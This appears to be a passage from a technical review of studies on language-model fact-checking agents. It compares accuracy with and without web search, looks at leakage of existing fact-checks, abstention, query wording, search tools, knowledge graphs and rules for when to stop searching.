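DeVerna and colleagues also built a database of short summaries of PolitiFact's articles. In the "curated" condition, a program retrieved the summaries most similar to the claim and put them in the prompt. The table gives the macro F1 of the models tested with search. The curated conditions shown used six summaries.

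| Model | Neither | Search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score and raised its accuracy to 77%. Both Gemini models did slightly worse with search. Of 6,137 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only 14 contained a web address, and Flash Thinking's answers contained none. The Gemini models may have rarely searched, or they may have searched without citing the results. If they rarely searched, the experiment is a weak test of how well they used evidence, because they had very little of it.

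In the OpenAI comparison, the search versions were separate models released in March 2025, while the versions without search dated from July and November 2024. Other changes between the releases could explain some of the 50-point gain, though probably not most of it.

A more serious problem is fact-check leakage. Unlike Quelle and Bovet, DeVerna and colleagues left PolitiFact's pages in the search results. GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and the smaller GPT-4o mini Search did so in 44%. Those articles state the grade, so the models could succeed by finding and repeating it.

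The model can't have reached all its other answers this way unless it often used PolitiFact without linking to it. Even if GPT-4o Search was right every time it linked to the original article, reaching 77% overall required it to be right on at least 57% of the remaining claims, which is about twice its accuracy without search. But some of those answers may have relied on an uncited PolitiFact page or another organisation's fact-check, since DeVerna and colleagues found that both models cited fact-checking sites more than any other kind of source. The experiment gives a good idea of how a person would fare when asking about a claim that journalists have already checked, but it is a weak test of checking a new claim.

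The same objection applies more strongly to the curated summaries, because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The right summary was among the top three for 96% of the claims and among the top six for 98%, so a model could score well by recognising which summary matched the claim and copying its verdict. This weakens DeVerna and colleagues' argument that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information and reason well enough once they have it.

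A score of 0.90 therefore shows that models can match a claim to an existing fact-check, but not that they can weigh evidence and reach the right grade themselves. Testing that ability would require summaries of the evidence with the verdict and the article's conclusion removed. Even matching was too hard for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which reached only 0.38 with six summaries.

Matching is still useful because false claims often reappear in slightly different words or in another language, and a database of old fact-checks can catch them with little effort. But when the database had nothing on a claim, the models often graded it anyway, even though they were told to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant. A curated database is therefore a good first step for recurring claims, but it can't replace searching for evidence on new ones.

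More sources can also make results worse. GPT-4o mini scored 0.89 with the summaries alone, but the search version, given the same summaries, scored 0.81. The change of model may explain part of this drop. Accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, so most of the loss must have been on particular grades.

### One search or many on scientific claims

Neither PolitiFact study tested a single web search using the claim as the query, so neither shows how much an agent gains by choosing its own queries. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, compared no search, one search and repeated searching on 718 scientific claims. They also built their own agent, ProClaim.

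The claims come from five databases maintained by experts. Three cover molecular biology, with claims about proteins such as "CSK directly activates SRC". One lists planets outside the solar system, and one lists isomeric states, which are unusually long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei. A claim is labelled as supported if the database's curators accept it, and refuted if they rejected it or recorded evidence against it. A system could also answer "uncertain", but this never counted as agreeing with the label.

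All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning turned off. In single-pass retrieval, the model received the abstracts of the top five papers found for the claim. ReAct could take up to 20 steps with tools for searching the scientific literature. The team also gave these tools to Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents best known for programming. The table shows the percentage of all claims on which each system agreed with the label. The last column pools the five databases, and its first three figures are calculated from the rounded scores.

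| System | ConnectomeDB (305 claims) | SIGNOR (101) | ExTRI (125) | NASA planets (102) | NUBASE nuclei (85) | All 718 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53 | 63 | 21 | 7 | 5 | 37 |
| One search | 48 | 66 | 60 | 36 | 13 | 47 |
| ReAct | 70 | 78 | 74 | 55 | 18 | 64 |
| Claude Code | 74 | 83 | 82 | 55 | 22 | 68 |
| Codex | 74 | 86 | 79 | 57 | 19 | 68 |
| ProClaim | 78 | 80 | 72 | 66 | 52 | 73 |

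One search added about 10 points to the overall score, and letting the model choose further searches added another 17. Taken at face value, the further searches helped more than the first. However, the team chose the claims in a way that makes the score without search lower than it would be on an ordinary sample.

For ExTRI, the planets and the nuclei, Ai and colleagues removed claims that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, judged correctly without searching in all five attempts. They reasonably wanted to measure retrieval rather than memory, but the filter also removes claims that the prompt-only baseline would probably have judged correctly, and so increases the measured benefit of searching. The appendix describes the same filter for the supported claims in SIGNOR. Only ConnectomeDB appears to be unfiltered.

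ReAct's gain over no search was 17 points on ConnectomeDB, 53 on ExTRI and 48 on the planets. The ConnectomeDB figure is probably the better estimate of how much searching helps on claims not selected for difficulty, at least in this field.

The filter can't explain all of the low scores, though, because it removed only 7 of the 84 candidate nuclear claims. Abstention was a more important cause for those claims. Without search, Claude answered "uncertain" on 95% of the nuclear claims and 89% of the planet claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely abstained, and it agreed with the labels on 31% of the nuclear claims and 46% of the planet claims. Some of its correct answers were presumably guesses.

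Abstention matters on ConnectomeDB as well. Without search, Claude answered 75% of the claims and was right on about 71% of those. With ReAct, it answered 92% and was right on about 76%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering more claims, since its answers were only a little more reliable.

Single-pass retrieval lowered the score on ConnectomeDB from 53% to 48%. Ai and colleagues attribute the drop to too many "refuted" verdicts. Their instructions allowed that verdict if a thorough search found nothing to support the claim, and the model seems to have treated five abstracts as a thorough search. Abstracts often leave out the interaction a claim is about, even when the paper reports it.

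On the ConnectomeDB and SIGNOR claims together, the model scored 52.2% with five retrieved abstracts and only slightly higher, 60.3%, with one abstract that experts had cited for the claim. These claims often need evidence from several papers, or from parts of a paper that the abstract does not cover.

Some agents that searched repeatedly still did poorly. FIRE, a claim verifier that stops searching when the model's reported confidence is high enough, agreed with only 50% of the ConnectomeDB labels, slightly fewer than the model without search. It did well on the planets, at 70%. OpenScholar, a system for answering questions from scientific papers, abstained so often that its overall score was about 31%, also below the model without search.

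ProClaim's lead over the two general-purpose agents is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it comes largely from one small subset, the 85 nuclear claims. Without them, the lead shrinks from 5 points to about 1. Claude Code and Codex abstained on about 60% of the nuclear claims, while ProClaim abstained on 36%. Because 77 of these claims are labeled "supported", a program that always gave that answer would have scored 91% on them and beaten every system.

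ProClaim was also expensive. It processed about 612,000 input tokens per ConnectomeDB claim, compared with 91,000 for ReAct and 2,400 for a single search. Much of this was text resent at each step, which the provider charges for at a lower rate.

### Storing evidence and choosing when to stop

In an ordinary ReAct agent's context, useful sentences can get lost among long search results. ProClaim instead writes each relevant fact to a file, with its source and a note on whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracts these facts from the papers. The agent can consult the file before choosing its next search.

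To test whether this storage helps, Ai and colleagues took 200 claims, 40 from each database. They gave Claude different forms of evidence from the papers ProClaim had found and asked for a verdict in one step. Claude agreed with 65% of the labels when it read the abstracts, 70% with the full texts where available, and 77% with the extracted facts. The full ProClaim agent also scored 77%.

This is good evidence that a short list of facts is easier to judge than a collection of papers. The reason is less clear, because the list is shorter and also includes another model's notes on what each fact meant for the claim. Testing Claude on the list without those notes would show how much of the benefit comes from the shorter text.

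The team also compared ProClaim with a ReAct agent that had the same search tools and the same breakdown of each claim into smaller parts, but no stored file. That agent scored 60%, or 63% when it received extracted facts along with its search results. ProClaim scored 77%, but storage can't explain all of the difference. Claude scored 65% when given only the abstracts that ProClaim had found, which suggests that ProClaim was also better at finding papers. The systems also had different prompts, and ProClaim used more computation.

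A final experiment changed how ProClaim decides to stop. The team used 279 claims from another scientific dataset to train a small neural network that scores, from 0 to 1, whether the stored evidence is sufficient. The agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four checks. With this rule, it agreed with 77% of the labels on the 200 claims. When told to use all four rounds, it agreed with 65%, although it sometimes stopped early.

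The 12-point difference is statistically significant, but always using every round was an unusually weak rule to compare against. Randomly telling the agent whether to continue gave about 70%, and asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the evidence gave about 76%. The small network therefore did about as well as a much larger model. Ai and colleagues also report that the network beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 9 points, but that figure covers only the three databases where the network did best, and its lead over all five was about 4 points.

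### When the agent looks in the wrong place

An agent can also do much worse than the model alone. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 600 claims from six world regions, half true and half false. The false claims came from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP, and the true ones from prominent news outlets in each region. The agents could make up to 15 tool calls but could read only Wikipedia.

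The models could answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and an unclear verdict counted as an error. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.8% when it searched Wikipedia, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.8% to 48.5%. Llama 3.3 lost only 2 points, from 82.2% to 80.2%. Coelho and colleagues describe the GPT-4o and Claude agents as worse than random guessing, but the results look different when each type of verdict is counted separately.

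| Model and set-up | Correct | Wrong | Unclear | Correct when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 390 | 26 | 184 | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 197 | 7 | 396 | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no search | 509 | 42 | 49 | 92.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | 291 | 24 | 285 | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.3, no search | 493 | 100 | 7 | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3, Wikipedia | 481 | 95 | 24 | 83.5% |

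None of the models gave more wrong verdicts after searching, but GPT-4o and Claude abstained far more often, mostly on claims they would otherwise have got right. They seem to have abstained because the search found no Wikipedia passage about the claim. Wikipedia is a poor source for checking many news claims because it would not normally mention, for example, a false quotation that spread on social media for a week.

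In one example, GPT-4o checked invented quotes in which Vladimir Putin supposedly criticised the lifestyle of rich Africans. It opened the Wikipedia article on Putin and tried to open two sections that didn't exist, the first called "Controversies". It then read the section on his public image and answered "false". The answer was correct, but the part of that section shown in the paper is unrelated to the quotes.

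Whether the increase in abstentions is harmful depends on how the system is used. A newsroom that passes unclear claims to a journalist might accept GPT-4o's 396 abstentions because wrong verdicts fall from 26 to 7. Someone who wants an immediate answer would be better off with the model alone. A single accuracy figure that counts "unclear" as an error can't show which option is better for each use.

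The regional differences were large even without search. Coelho and colleagues grouped North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South. Claude's accuracy without search was 92.0% for the North and 77.7% for the South. With Wikipedia, Claude's gap grew from 14 points to 29. Llama's grew from 14 to 16, and GPT-4o's stayed at about 19. Uneven coverage in Wikipedia is a plausible cause of the increase for Claude, but the experiment did not measure how much information Wikipedia had on each claim.

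When the team gave the models the news article or fact-check each claim came from, accuracy was at least 97% in every region. Like the PolitiFact summaries, these texts contained the answer, so the result mostly shows that the models could read them.

A study of smaller open models had a less clear result. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, tested Llama 3 and models from Mistral on 1,050 claims. The models could make at most one search, on Google or Wikipedia, and received three results. The team limited Google to results from before the claim to keep out later fact-checks.

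Fontana and colleagues contradict themselves on whether searching helped. In their results section, they report that searching Google and Wikipedia improved the models' performance, especially when the models received summaries instead of snippets or full pages. In the abstract and conclusion, they report no meaningful improvement. The effect was probably small. The models could search only once, so the study can't show whether repeated searching would have helped.

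All of these models did worse than RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that the team had trained on labelled claims. RoBERTa saw only the claim and no evidence, so it must have learned which topics and phrasings tend to go with false claims in this dataset, much as BART learned the labelling habits of FEVER. These patterns can produce a high test score, but they give a reader no reason to believe the verdict on a particular claim.

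### What decides whether searching helps

How much searching helps depends mostly on whether the model already knows the answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compares questions that models can answer from memory with questions beyond their knowledge. Without search, all the models tested were right on 98.5% to 99.5% of the first kind, so searching could add at most 1.5 points. They were right on only 19% to 39% of the second kind, partly because they often abstained. Searching could not have raised that score to 100%, because some questions referred to an unnamed article or had a wrong answer in the key.

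The measured gain from search can therefore depend mostly on the mix of known and unknown claims in the test. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the claims it knows and 30% of the others, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Its accuracy without search is 64.5%. An agent that searches for every claim and is right 80% of the time raises this to 80%, although it does 19 points worse on the claims the model knew. An agent that could identify the unknown claims and search only for those would reach 89.5%.

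Searching clearly helps with facts that have changed since training. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models checked claims about facts such as company revenues, sports results and whether a person is still alive. Search raised accuracy by 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and by 42.1 points for the larger gpt-oss-120b. These figures leave out abstentions, so they measure how often the verdicts were right, not how many claims the models judged.

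The agent still has to read the right text. In that study, 20.2% of the open models' answers to sports questions were out of date when they relied on snippets alone, compared with 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. The questions in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, but the result fits the common problem of search engines showing old snippets for pages that have changed.

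Current commercial chatbots can be very accurate on recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports 88.1% average accuracy on questions written each day from new stories, and the best models reached about 95%. These scores can't be compared with those of a model that did not search, but few of the answers could have been in the training data. The questions were also about facts that news outlets had just reported, which are easier to check than claims nobody has written about.

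Searching helps little when a claim is hard to rate because of its wording or the grading scale. More results would not have helped GPT-4 decide whether a claim about a disputed "ransom" was Half True or Mostly False. Searching hurts accuracy when the model would have been right from memory and the search returns too little, especially if the model treats an empty result as evidence against the claim. An agent that can search only one collection should therefore be told what the collection covers, and that finding nothing there is weak evidence about claims outside that coverage.

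## Writing queries and reaching the right pages

A search may turn up nothing useful because of the query, the search engine, the agent's reading of the results, or gaps in the collection. The fix depends on the cause. An agent can reword a query or open a page it skipped, but it can't find a page that the collection doesn't contain.

### Where the evidence gets lost

Sometimes the query leaves out the detail that decides the claim. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows an agent checking a claim that oil and gas prices in June 2008 and March 2022 prove that oil companies are price gouging. The agent searched for the price of oil in each month and found that oil was cheaper in 2022. It never looked up the price of gas, so it answered "false" without knowing whether drivers were paying more for fuel made from cheaper oil, which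 is presumably the point of the claim.

Even a sensible query fails if the search engine ranks the right page too low. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social media post that reads roughly "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast". The scientific abstract that supports the post shares no words with it, and the search returned an unrelated paper on sea-surface temperature.

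Embedding search can match passages that use different wording, but *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns that embedding models trained on general text may do poorly on specialised text such as scientific papers. Usmanova and colleagues got mixed results when they compared a system that uses embeddings with a simple keyword method. On expert-written biomedical claims, the embedding system found 73% of the reference abstracts in its first five results, and the keyword method found 22%. On AVeriTeC, the keyword method did slightly better, with 13% against 7%. The two methods miss different pages, which is the usual argument for merging their results.

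A search can also return the right page with a snippet that omits the sentence needed to check the claim. In August 2026, *Retrieved but Not Read* asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's own site for Chriss's name, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. The query contributed to the error, because searching for the former chief executive's name favours pages from his time in the job.

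Across seven model set-ups given the same search results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited an opened page. A smaller test made a fairer comparison by using the same claims with and without the page in the prompt. The open model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page among the search results, and none when the page was in the prompt. It had not opened a page in any of the 14 failures.

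Finally, the page may not be in the collection. A claim about a town council's vote might depend on minutes that nobody has archived. Missing pages are common even in collections made for fact-checking. Pavlíček and colleagues found that the web stores for AVeriTeC contained every page the annotators had cited for only 39 of 99 claims. The other 60 claims may still be checkable, since other pages may state the same facts.

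It can be hard to tell a bad query from a bad search ranking, since the agent misses the page either way. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) have another model read the agent's queries and decide whether they were aimed at the missing fact. If they were, the researchers attribute the failure to the search engine, and otherwise to the query. Their test uses questions instead of claims, but the method would work for both.

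### The same model with different search tools

Hu and colleagues also changed the search tool while keeping the model the same. They used 144 questions about facts that change quickly, and many of the questions need several pieces of evidence to answer.

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 accuracy (%) | Qwen3.8-27B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 16.7 |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Tavily | 41.0 | 40.3 |
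| Anthropic's web search | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1 | 42.4 |

GPT-5.4 did better with search than from memory only when it used OpenAI's tool. DuckDuckGo lowered its score by 12.5 points but raised the score of Qwen, a smaller open model, by 15.2, so the quality of the engine can't fully explain the results. Qwen got fewer answers right from memory, so poor search results could do less damage to its score. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.4 to work with OpenAI's tool, though the experiment doesn't test this.

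In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) got nearly the opposite result for built-in search. In runs from August 2026, GPT-5 answered 71.4% of 288 questions correctly with OpenAI's built-in search and 90.9% with a separate program that searched Google. The other three models, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, also scored 19 to 25 points higher with Google. Kale attributes most of the failures of built-in search to badly worded queries and poor choices of source.

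Differences between the questions probably explain much of the disagreement. Kale's questions needed a single current fact, such as who runs a company, and the models could make at most two built-in searches. A plain Google search is hard to beat on such questions. Hu and colleagues' questions often required the model to combine several facts, so how well the model and the tool worked together mattered more. In either case, an accuracy figure applies to a specific pairing of model and search tool, and may not hold if a developer replaces the tool.

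### One model to write queries and another to search

Tian and colleagues divided the work between two models. The main model reads the claim, reasons about it and writes up to ten queries, but can't search the web. A second model receives only the query, searches the web and returns a summary. Because the second model never sees the claim, it can't judge it, and how useful its summary is depends heavily on how the main model worded the query.

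The team used two versions of the second model. One was a ready-made Cohere chat model with web search. The other sent the query to DuckDuckGo and had GPT-3.5 summarise the top ten results.

The test set was 588 claims from LIAR-New, 495 on the false side of PolitiFact's scale and 93 on the true side. The main model had to answer "true" or "false". The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

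| Main model | No search | Cohere search | DuckDuckGo search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 58.4 ± 6.4 | 57.5 ± 2.1 | not reported |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.9 ± 7.6 | 58.6 ± 7.6 | 56.9 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.3 ± 5.8 | 64.7 ± 5.3 | 60.3 ± 9.9 |
| GPT-4-0613 (100 claims) | 47.8 ± 9.2 | 68.3 ± 14.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4-0125 | 58.9 ± 7.7 | 71.7 ± 4.5 | 70.3 ± 8.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1 ± 3.6 | 71.3 ± 6.6 | 67.1 ± 6.6 |

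Every model except Vicuna scored higher with search, but the intervals are wide. GPT-4-0125 with Cohere is the only combination whose interval with search lies entirely above its interval without search. The intervals reflect only how much the score varied when the team repeated the test on the same claims. A new sample of claims would add uncertainty, especially because this sample contained so few true claims.

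The gains look much smaller in plain accuracy. The scores published for each label imply that GPT-4-0125 recognised 14 of the 93 true claims without search and 40 with it. With search it also accepted 21 false claims, up from 10. Its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.4%, while a program that always answered "false" would have scored 84.2%. For GPT-4-0613, the 20-point gain in macro F1 corresponds to one more correct verdict in 100. With search it recognised 7 of the 11 true claims instead of none, but it also accepted more false ones.

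Search made the models better at accepting true claims, much as it did for GPT-3.5 in Quelle and Bovet's experiment, but it didn't help them catch more false ones. Macro F1 is still a reasonable measure here, since a checker that rejects nearly every true statement isn't much use.

Tian and colleagues suspect that the stronger models gained more because they wrote better queries. In a preliminary look, GPT-4-0613's queries were more concise than GPT-3.5's and returned more relevant results. Cohere's model scored only 63.9 ± 3.5 when it received the whole claim and handled every step itself, about eight points below GPT-4-0125 with the same search service. That gap could come from GPT-4's queries or from its judgment of the results. Giving one model's search results to another would separate the two, but they left that for later work.

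The agents used few of the ten searches they were allowed. GPT-4 averaged between 1.1 and 1.2 per claim, and no model averaged more than 1.7. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from one well-chosen query rather than from follow-up searches.

### More results, fewer fact-checks and only Wikipedia

PolitiFact was by far the most common source in the Cohere searches, and GPT-4 used it 3,690 times, more than the next nine sites combined. The claims also came from PolitiFact, so the searches could return the site's own fact-checks, and the headline gain from 58.9 to 71.7 includes this leakage. The team measured its effect by blocking PolitiFact in the DuckDuckGo version, and then reduced the number of results that went into the summary.

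| DuckDuckGo set-up | GPT-3.5 macro F1 | GPT-4-0125 macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 results, PolitiFact allowed | 60.3 ± 9.9 | 70.3 ± 8.5 |
| 10 results, PolitiFact blocked | 60.3 ± 4.9 | 66.9 ± 6.5 |
| 5 results, PolitiFact blocked | 58.7 ± 4.7 | 64.7 ± 4.3 |
| 2 results, PolitiFact blocked | 56.5 ± 4.0 | 63.7 ± 3.4 |

Blocking PolitiFact lowered GPT-4's score by 3.4 points and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. GPT-4 still scored eight points higher than it did without search, though the intervals overlap. The block removed only one source of leakage. The fact-checking sites Snopes and Check Your Fact were among the ten most common sources in the Cohere searches, and the DuckDuckGo version could presumably still reach them.

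Both models scored three or four points lower with two search results than with ten. The difference is within the margin of error, but a real drop is plausible because each extra result is another chance to reach the right page.

The team also reports that a stronger summariser gave better results, but the evidence for this is weak. With GPT-3.5 as the main model and PolitiFact blocked, the score was 62.8 with Mixtral writing the summaries, 63.5 with GPT-3.5 and 64.8 with GPT-4. The paper gives two scores for the set-up with GPT-3.5 in both roles, 60.3 and 63.5, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4.

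GPT-3.5 did worse when it searched Wikipedia instead of the web than when it didn't search at all. Three Wikipedia set-ups scored between 48.9 and 50.1, compared with 59.3 from memory and 60.3 with DuckDuckGo and PolitiFact excluded. Wikipedia also hurt GPT-4o and Claude in the experiment by Coelho and colleagues, but those models mostly abstained. GPT-3.5 had to choose "true" or "false", so missing evidence could lead to a wrong verdict. The Wikipedia set-ups also used embedding search instead of DuckDuckGo, so the switch to Wikipedia may not explain the whole drop.

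Searching the web did not help the models check claims that come from Wikipedia. GPT-4-0125 scored 84.7 on FEVER 2.0 without search and 84.6 with it, while GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9 ± 2.0 to 71.0 ± 1.2. Tian and colleagues think the models had already learned most of these facts in training. On three other datasets, GPT-4's score rose by half a point or less with search.

One of those three was X-FACT, a multilingual set on which GPT-4 scored only 57%, so the claims can't all have been too easy. But the model searched less than once for every two X-FACT claims, and sometimes wrote that it didn't need to. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much searching could have helped there.

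The models were also poor at judging whether a search had succeeded, and an agent that can't recognise a failed search has little reason to try a different query. GPT-4 rated the accuracy and completeness of each search summary from 0 to 100, but its ratings had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether the final verdict was correct.

### Which missing details a search can supply

*Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) sorted the LIAR-New claims that were hard or impossible to verify by the kind of context they lacked. Tian and colleagues used those categories to compare each model's scores with and without search.

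Search helped most when a claim lacked written evidence, such as a document or report that would settle it. All four models in this comparison improved on those claims. Gains were smaller when the missing item was a photo, video or recording, probably because news articles describe such material in words. Search also helped somewhat when a date was missing.

The results were mixed when the claim didn't name the speaker or the place, and some models did much worse with search. For example, thousands of pages match the words in the claim "crime has doubled in the city since the mayor took office", but those words don't identify the city. The agent may find accurate figures for the wrong place and confidently give the wrong verdict.

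Tian and colleagues suggest another reason for the location losses. Most LIAR-New claims are about the United States, and GPT-4 tends to assume an American setting when a claim doesn't give one. That assumption is usually right for this dataset, but a search result from another country may lead the model to drop it. If so, some of the loss comes from the mix of claims and might not appear in a more international dataset. Some of the groups were also small, since the team excluded only those with fewer than 20 claims.

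More surprisingly, search made no difference on the claims that contained enough context, although these should be the easiest to turn into a good query. The models may have already known enough to judge them. PolitiFact's articles could also explain part of the pattern, because a few distinctive words from an incomplete claim may be enough to find the article about it, which gives the speaker, the place and the verdict. A new claim would have no such article, so the missing details would be much harder to find.

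An agent should try to find out who made a claim, and when and where, before it looks for evidence. If the text and its source don't make this clear, the agent has good reason to ask the user or abstain, because a search will often return the wrong context.

### One search, a second round and reference evidence

Giving a model reference evidence suggests how much an agent could gain from finding the right pages. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same claims with different evidence. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about climate that systems check against 394,269 scientific abstracts.

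In the single-search condition, a keyword search picked three passages from a fixed collection. In the two-round condition, Claude could give a verdict after the first search or ask for a second, which returned eight passages. It asked for a second search on 16 of the AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the ClimateCheck claims.

| Evidence given to Claude | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
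|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| One search | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Second round where requested | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |
| Reference evidence | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

With samples this small, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 13 points. On AVeriTeC, reference evidence beats even the two-round agent by 25 claims, which is far too many to be chance. The benefit of the second round is much less certain. The paper gives only totals, so the second round may have corrected six verdicts and spoiled none, or corrected eight and spoiled two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that one-sided about 3% of the time in the first case and about 11% in the second. The loss of two claims on ClimateCheck could easily be chance.

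Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, because they changed only the evidence and kept the model the same. But Claude got 51 AVeriTeC claims right with no evidence and only 55 with the reference evidence. Most of the gap between one search and reference evidence therefore comes from poor passages making Claude's answers worse. A model that ignored useless passages would have stayed near 51, so the low score with one search also depends on how Claude responded to them.

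Claude may have responded reasonably. Under the team's published prompts, models should choose "not enough evidence" when the evidence doesn't settle the claim. If Claude did this after reading three irrelevant passages, its answer would fit the evidence but count as an error. Its score without evidence may also overstate its ability, because AVeriTeC has been public since 2023 and Claude could have seen the original fact-checks in training.

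In the same team's tests of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, retrieved passages raised accuracy by 6.8 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 19.4 points on ClimateCheck, where claims and evidence share few words. None of these tests used a live search engine, so Claude's 47.6% is a poor estimate of what an agent with web search would score.

### Adding a knowledge graph

If one collection lacks the evidence, an agent can search another. Several systems from 2026 combine web search with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as "Los Angeles County – located in – California". An agent can follow these links from one fact to the next without guessing the wording of a page. Because a graph's coverage is limited, *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) uses web search to fill the gaps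 for rare, new and time-sensitive facts.

In *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026) measured what each of their agent's evidence sources contributes. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o, first looks up the entities in a claim in Wikidata, a free knowledge graph. It follows up to four links outwards from them and keeps the most relevant facts at each step. If these facts don't settle the claim, the agent can extend the graph or search the web, adding any web findings to the graph.

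The table shows balanced accuracy with two labels, supported and refuted. HOVER is a set of claims that need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. The system follows a fixed procedure in the first three rows, while the agent in the last row chooses its own steps, using prompts that the team had tuned on other claims from FEVER and HOVER.

| Evidence source | FEVER (%) | HOVER (%) | LIAR-New (%) | AVeriTeC (%) |
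|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Web only | 79.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Graph and web | 85.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Graph and web, agent in control | 91.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Adding the Wikidata graph to web search raised the score by almost six points on FEVER, did not improve it on LIAR-New and lowered it by three points on AVeriTeC. This is as expected, given that Wikidata records birthplaces, release dates and office holders but not politicians' recent statements. Even the full system beat plain web search by only 0.8 points on AVeriTeC and 1.9 on LIAR-New, where the team tested just 200 claims.

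These figures don't match the paper's main results, which give the full system 81.3% on LIAR-New instead of 70.8%, and 72.8% on HOVER instead of 69.8%. The discrepancy changes how the system compares with FIRE, the strongest competing system on LIAR-New, which scored 72.8% there. The new system is 8.5 points ahead of FIRE according to the main results, but 2 points behind according to the lower figure.

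The graph often lacked enough evidence to check real-world claims. In 83% of the agent's errors on LIAR-New and 75% of those on AVeriTeC, it had asked for a web search after extending the graph, compared with 30% of its errors on FEVER. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph's coverage limits the system. They don't report how often the agent also asked for a web search on claims it got right, so we can't tell from these figures how many errors a larger graph would prevent.

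## Deciding whether to search again and when to stop

After each search, an agent either gives a verdict or looks for more evidence. PaLM stopped too soon on the Soyuz claim, while other ReAct runs kept repeating the same search. Builders can choose among four kinds of stopping rule to limit these errors.

| Stopping rule | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of searches | The bill is predictable | Easy claims get too many searches and hard ones too few |
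| The model's own confidence | Easy claims need few searches or none | An overconfident model stops with a wrong verdict |
| A separate check of the evidence | The agent can't stop merely because it feels sure | Each search needs an extra check |
| A rule learned from examples | The rule can be small and fast | It needs training data and may fail on other kinds of claim |

Many systems combine one of the last three with a maximum number of searches, since some claims never produce enough evidence.

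### FIRE: a verdict or another query

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the model's confidence decide. At each turn, one prompt asks the model for either a final answer a or a new query q:

f(c, E, k) = a if the model is confident, q if it is not

Here c is the claim, E is the evidence collected so far, and k is what the model learned in training. E starts empty, and the model can give a verdict from memory without searching. If it writes a query, a program sends it to Google and adds the returned snippets to E. The model then chooses again between searching and giving a verdict. If it reaches the maximum number of searches, a different prompt makes it give a verdict on the evidence it has.

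The model never outputs a numerical confidence score. It reasons about the claim and decides whether to stop in the same response, so developers can't set a confidence threshold for stopping or test the confidence separately.

The main comparison system that uses a fixed number of searches is SAFE, a 2024 system that breaks a long text into individual facts and checks each one with Google. It also writes its queries one at a time, but it judges the evidence only after completing all the searches. In the FIRE experiments, it made about five searches per claim.

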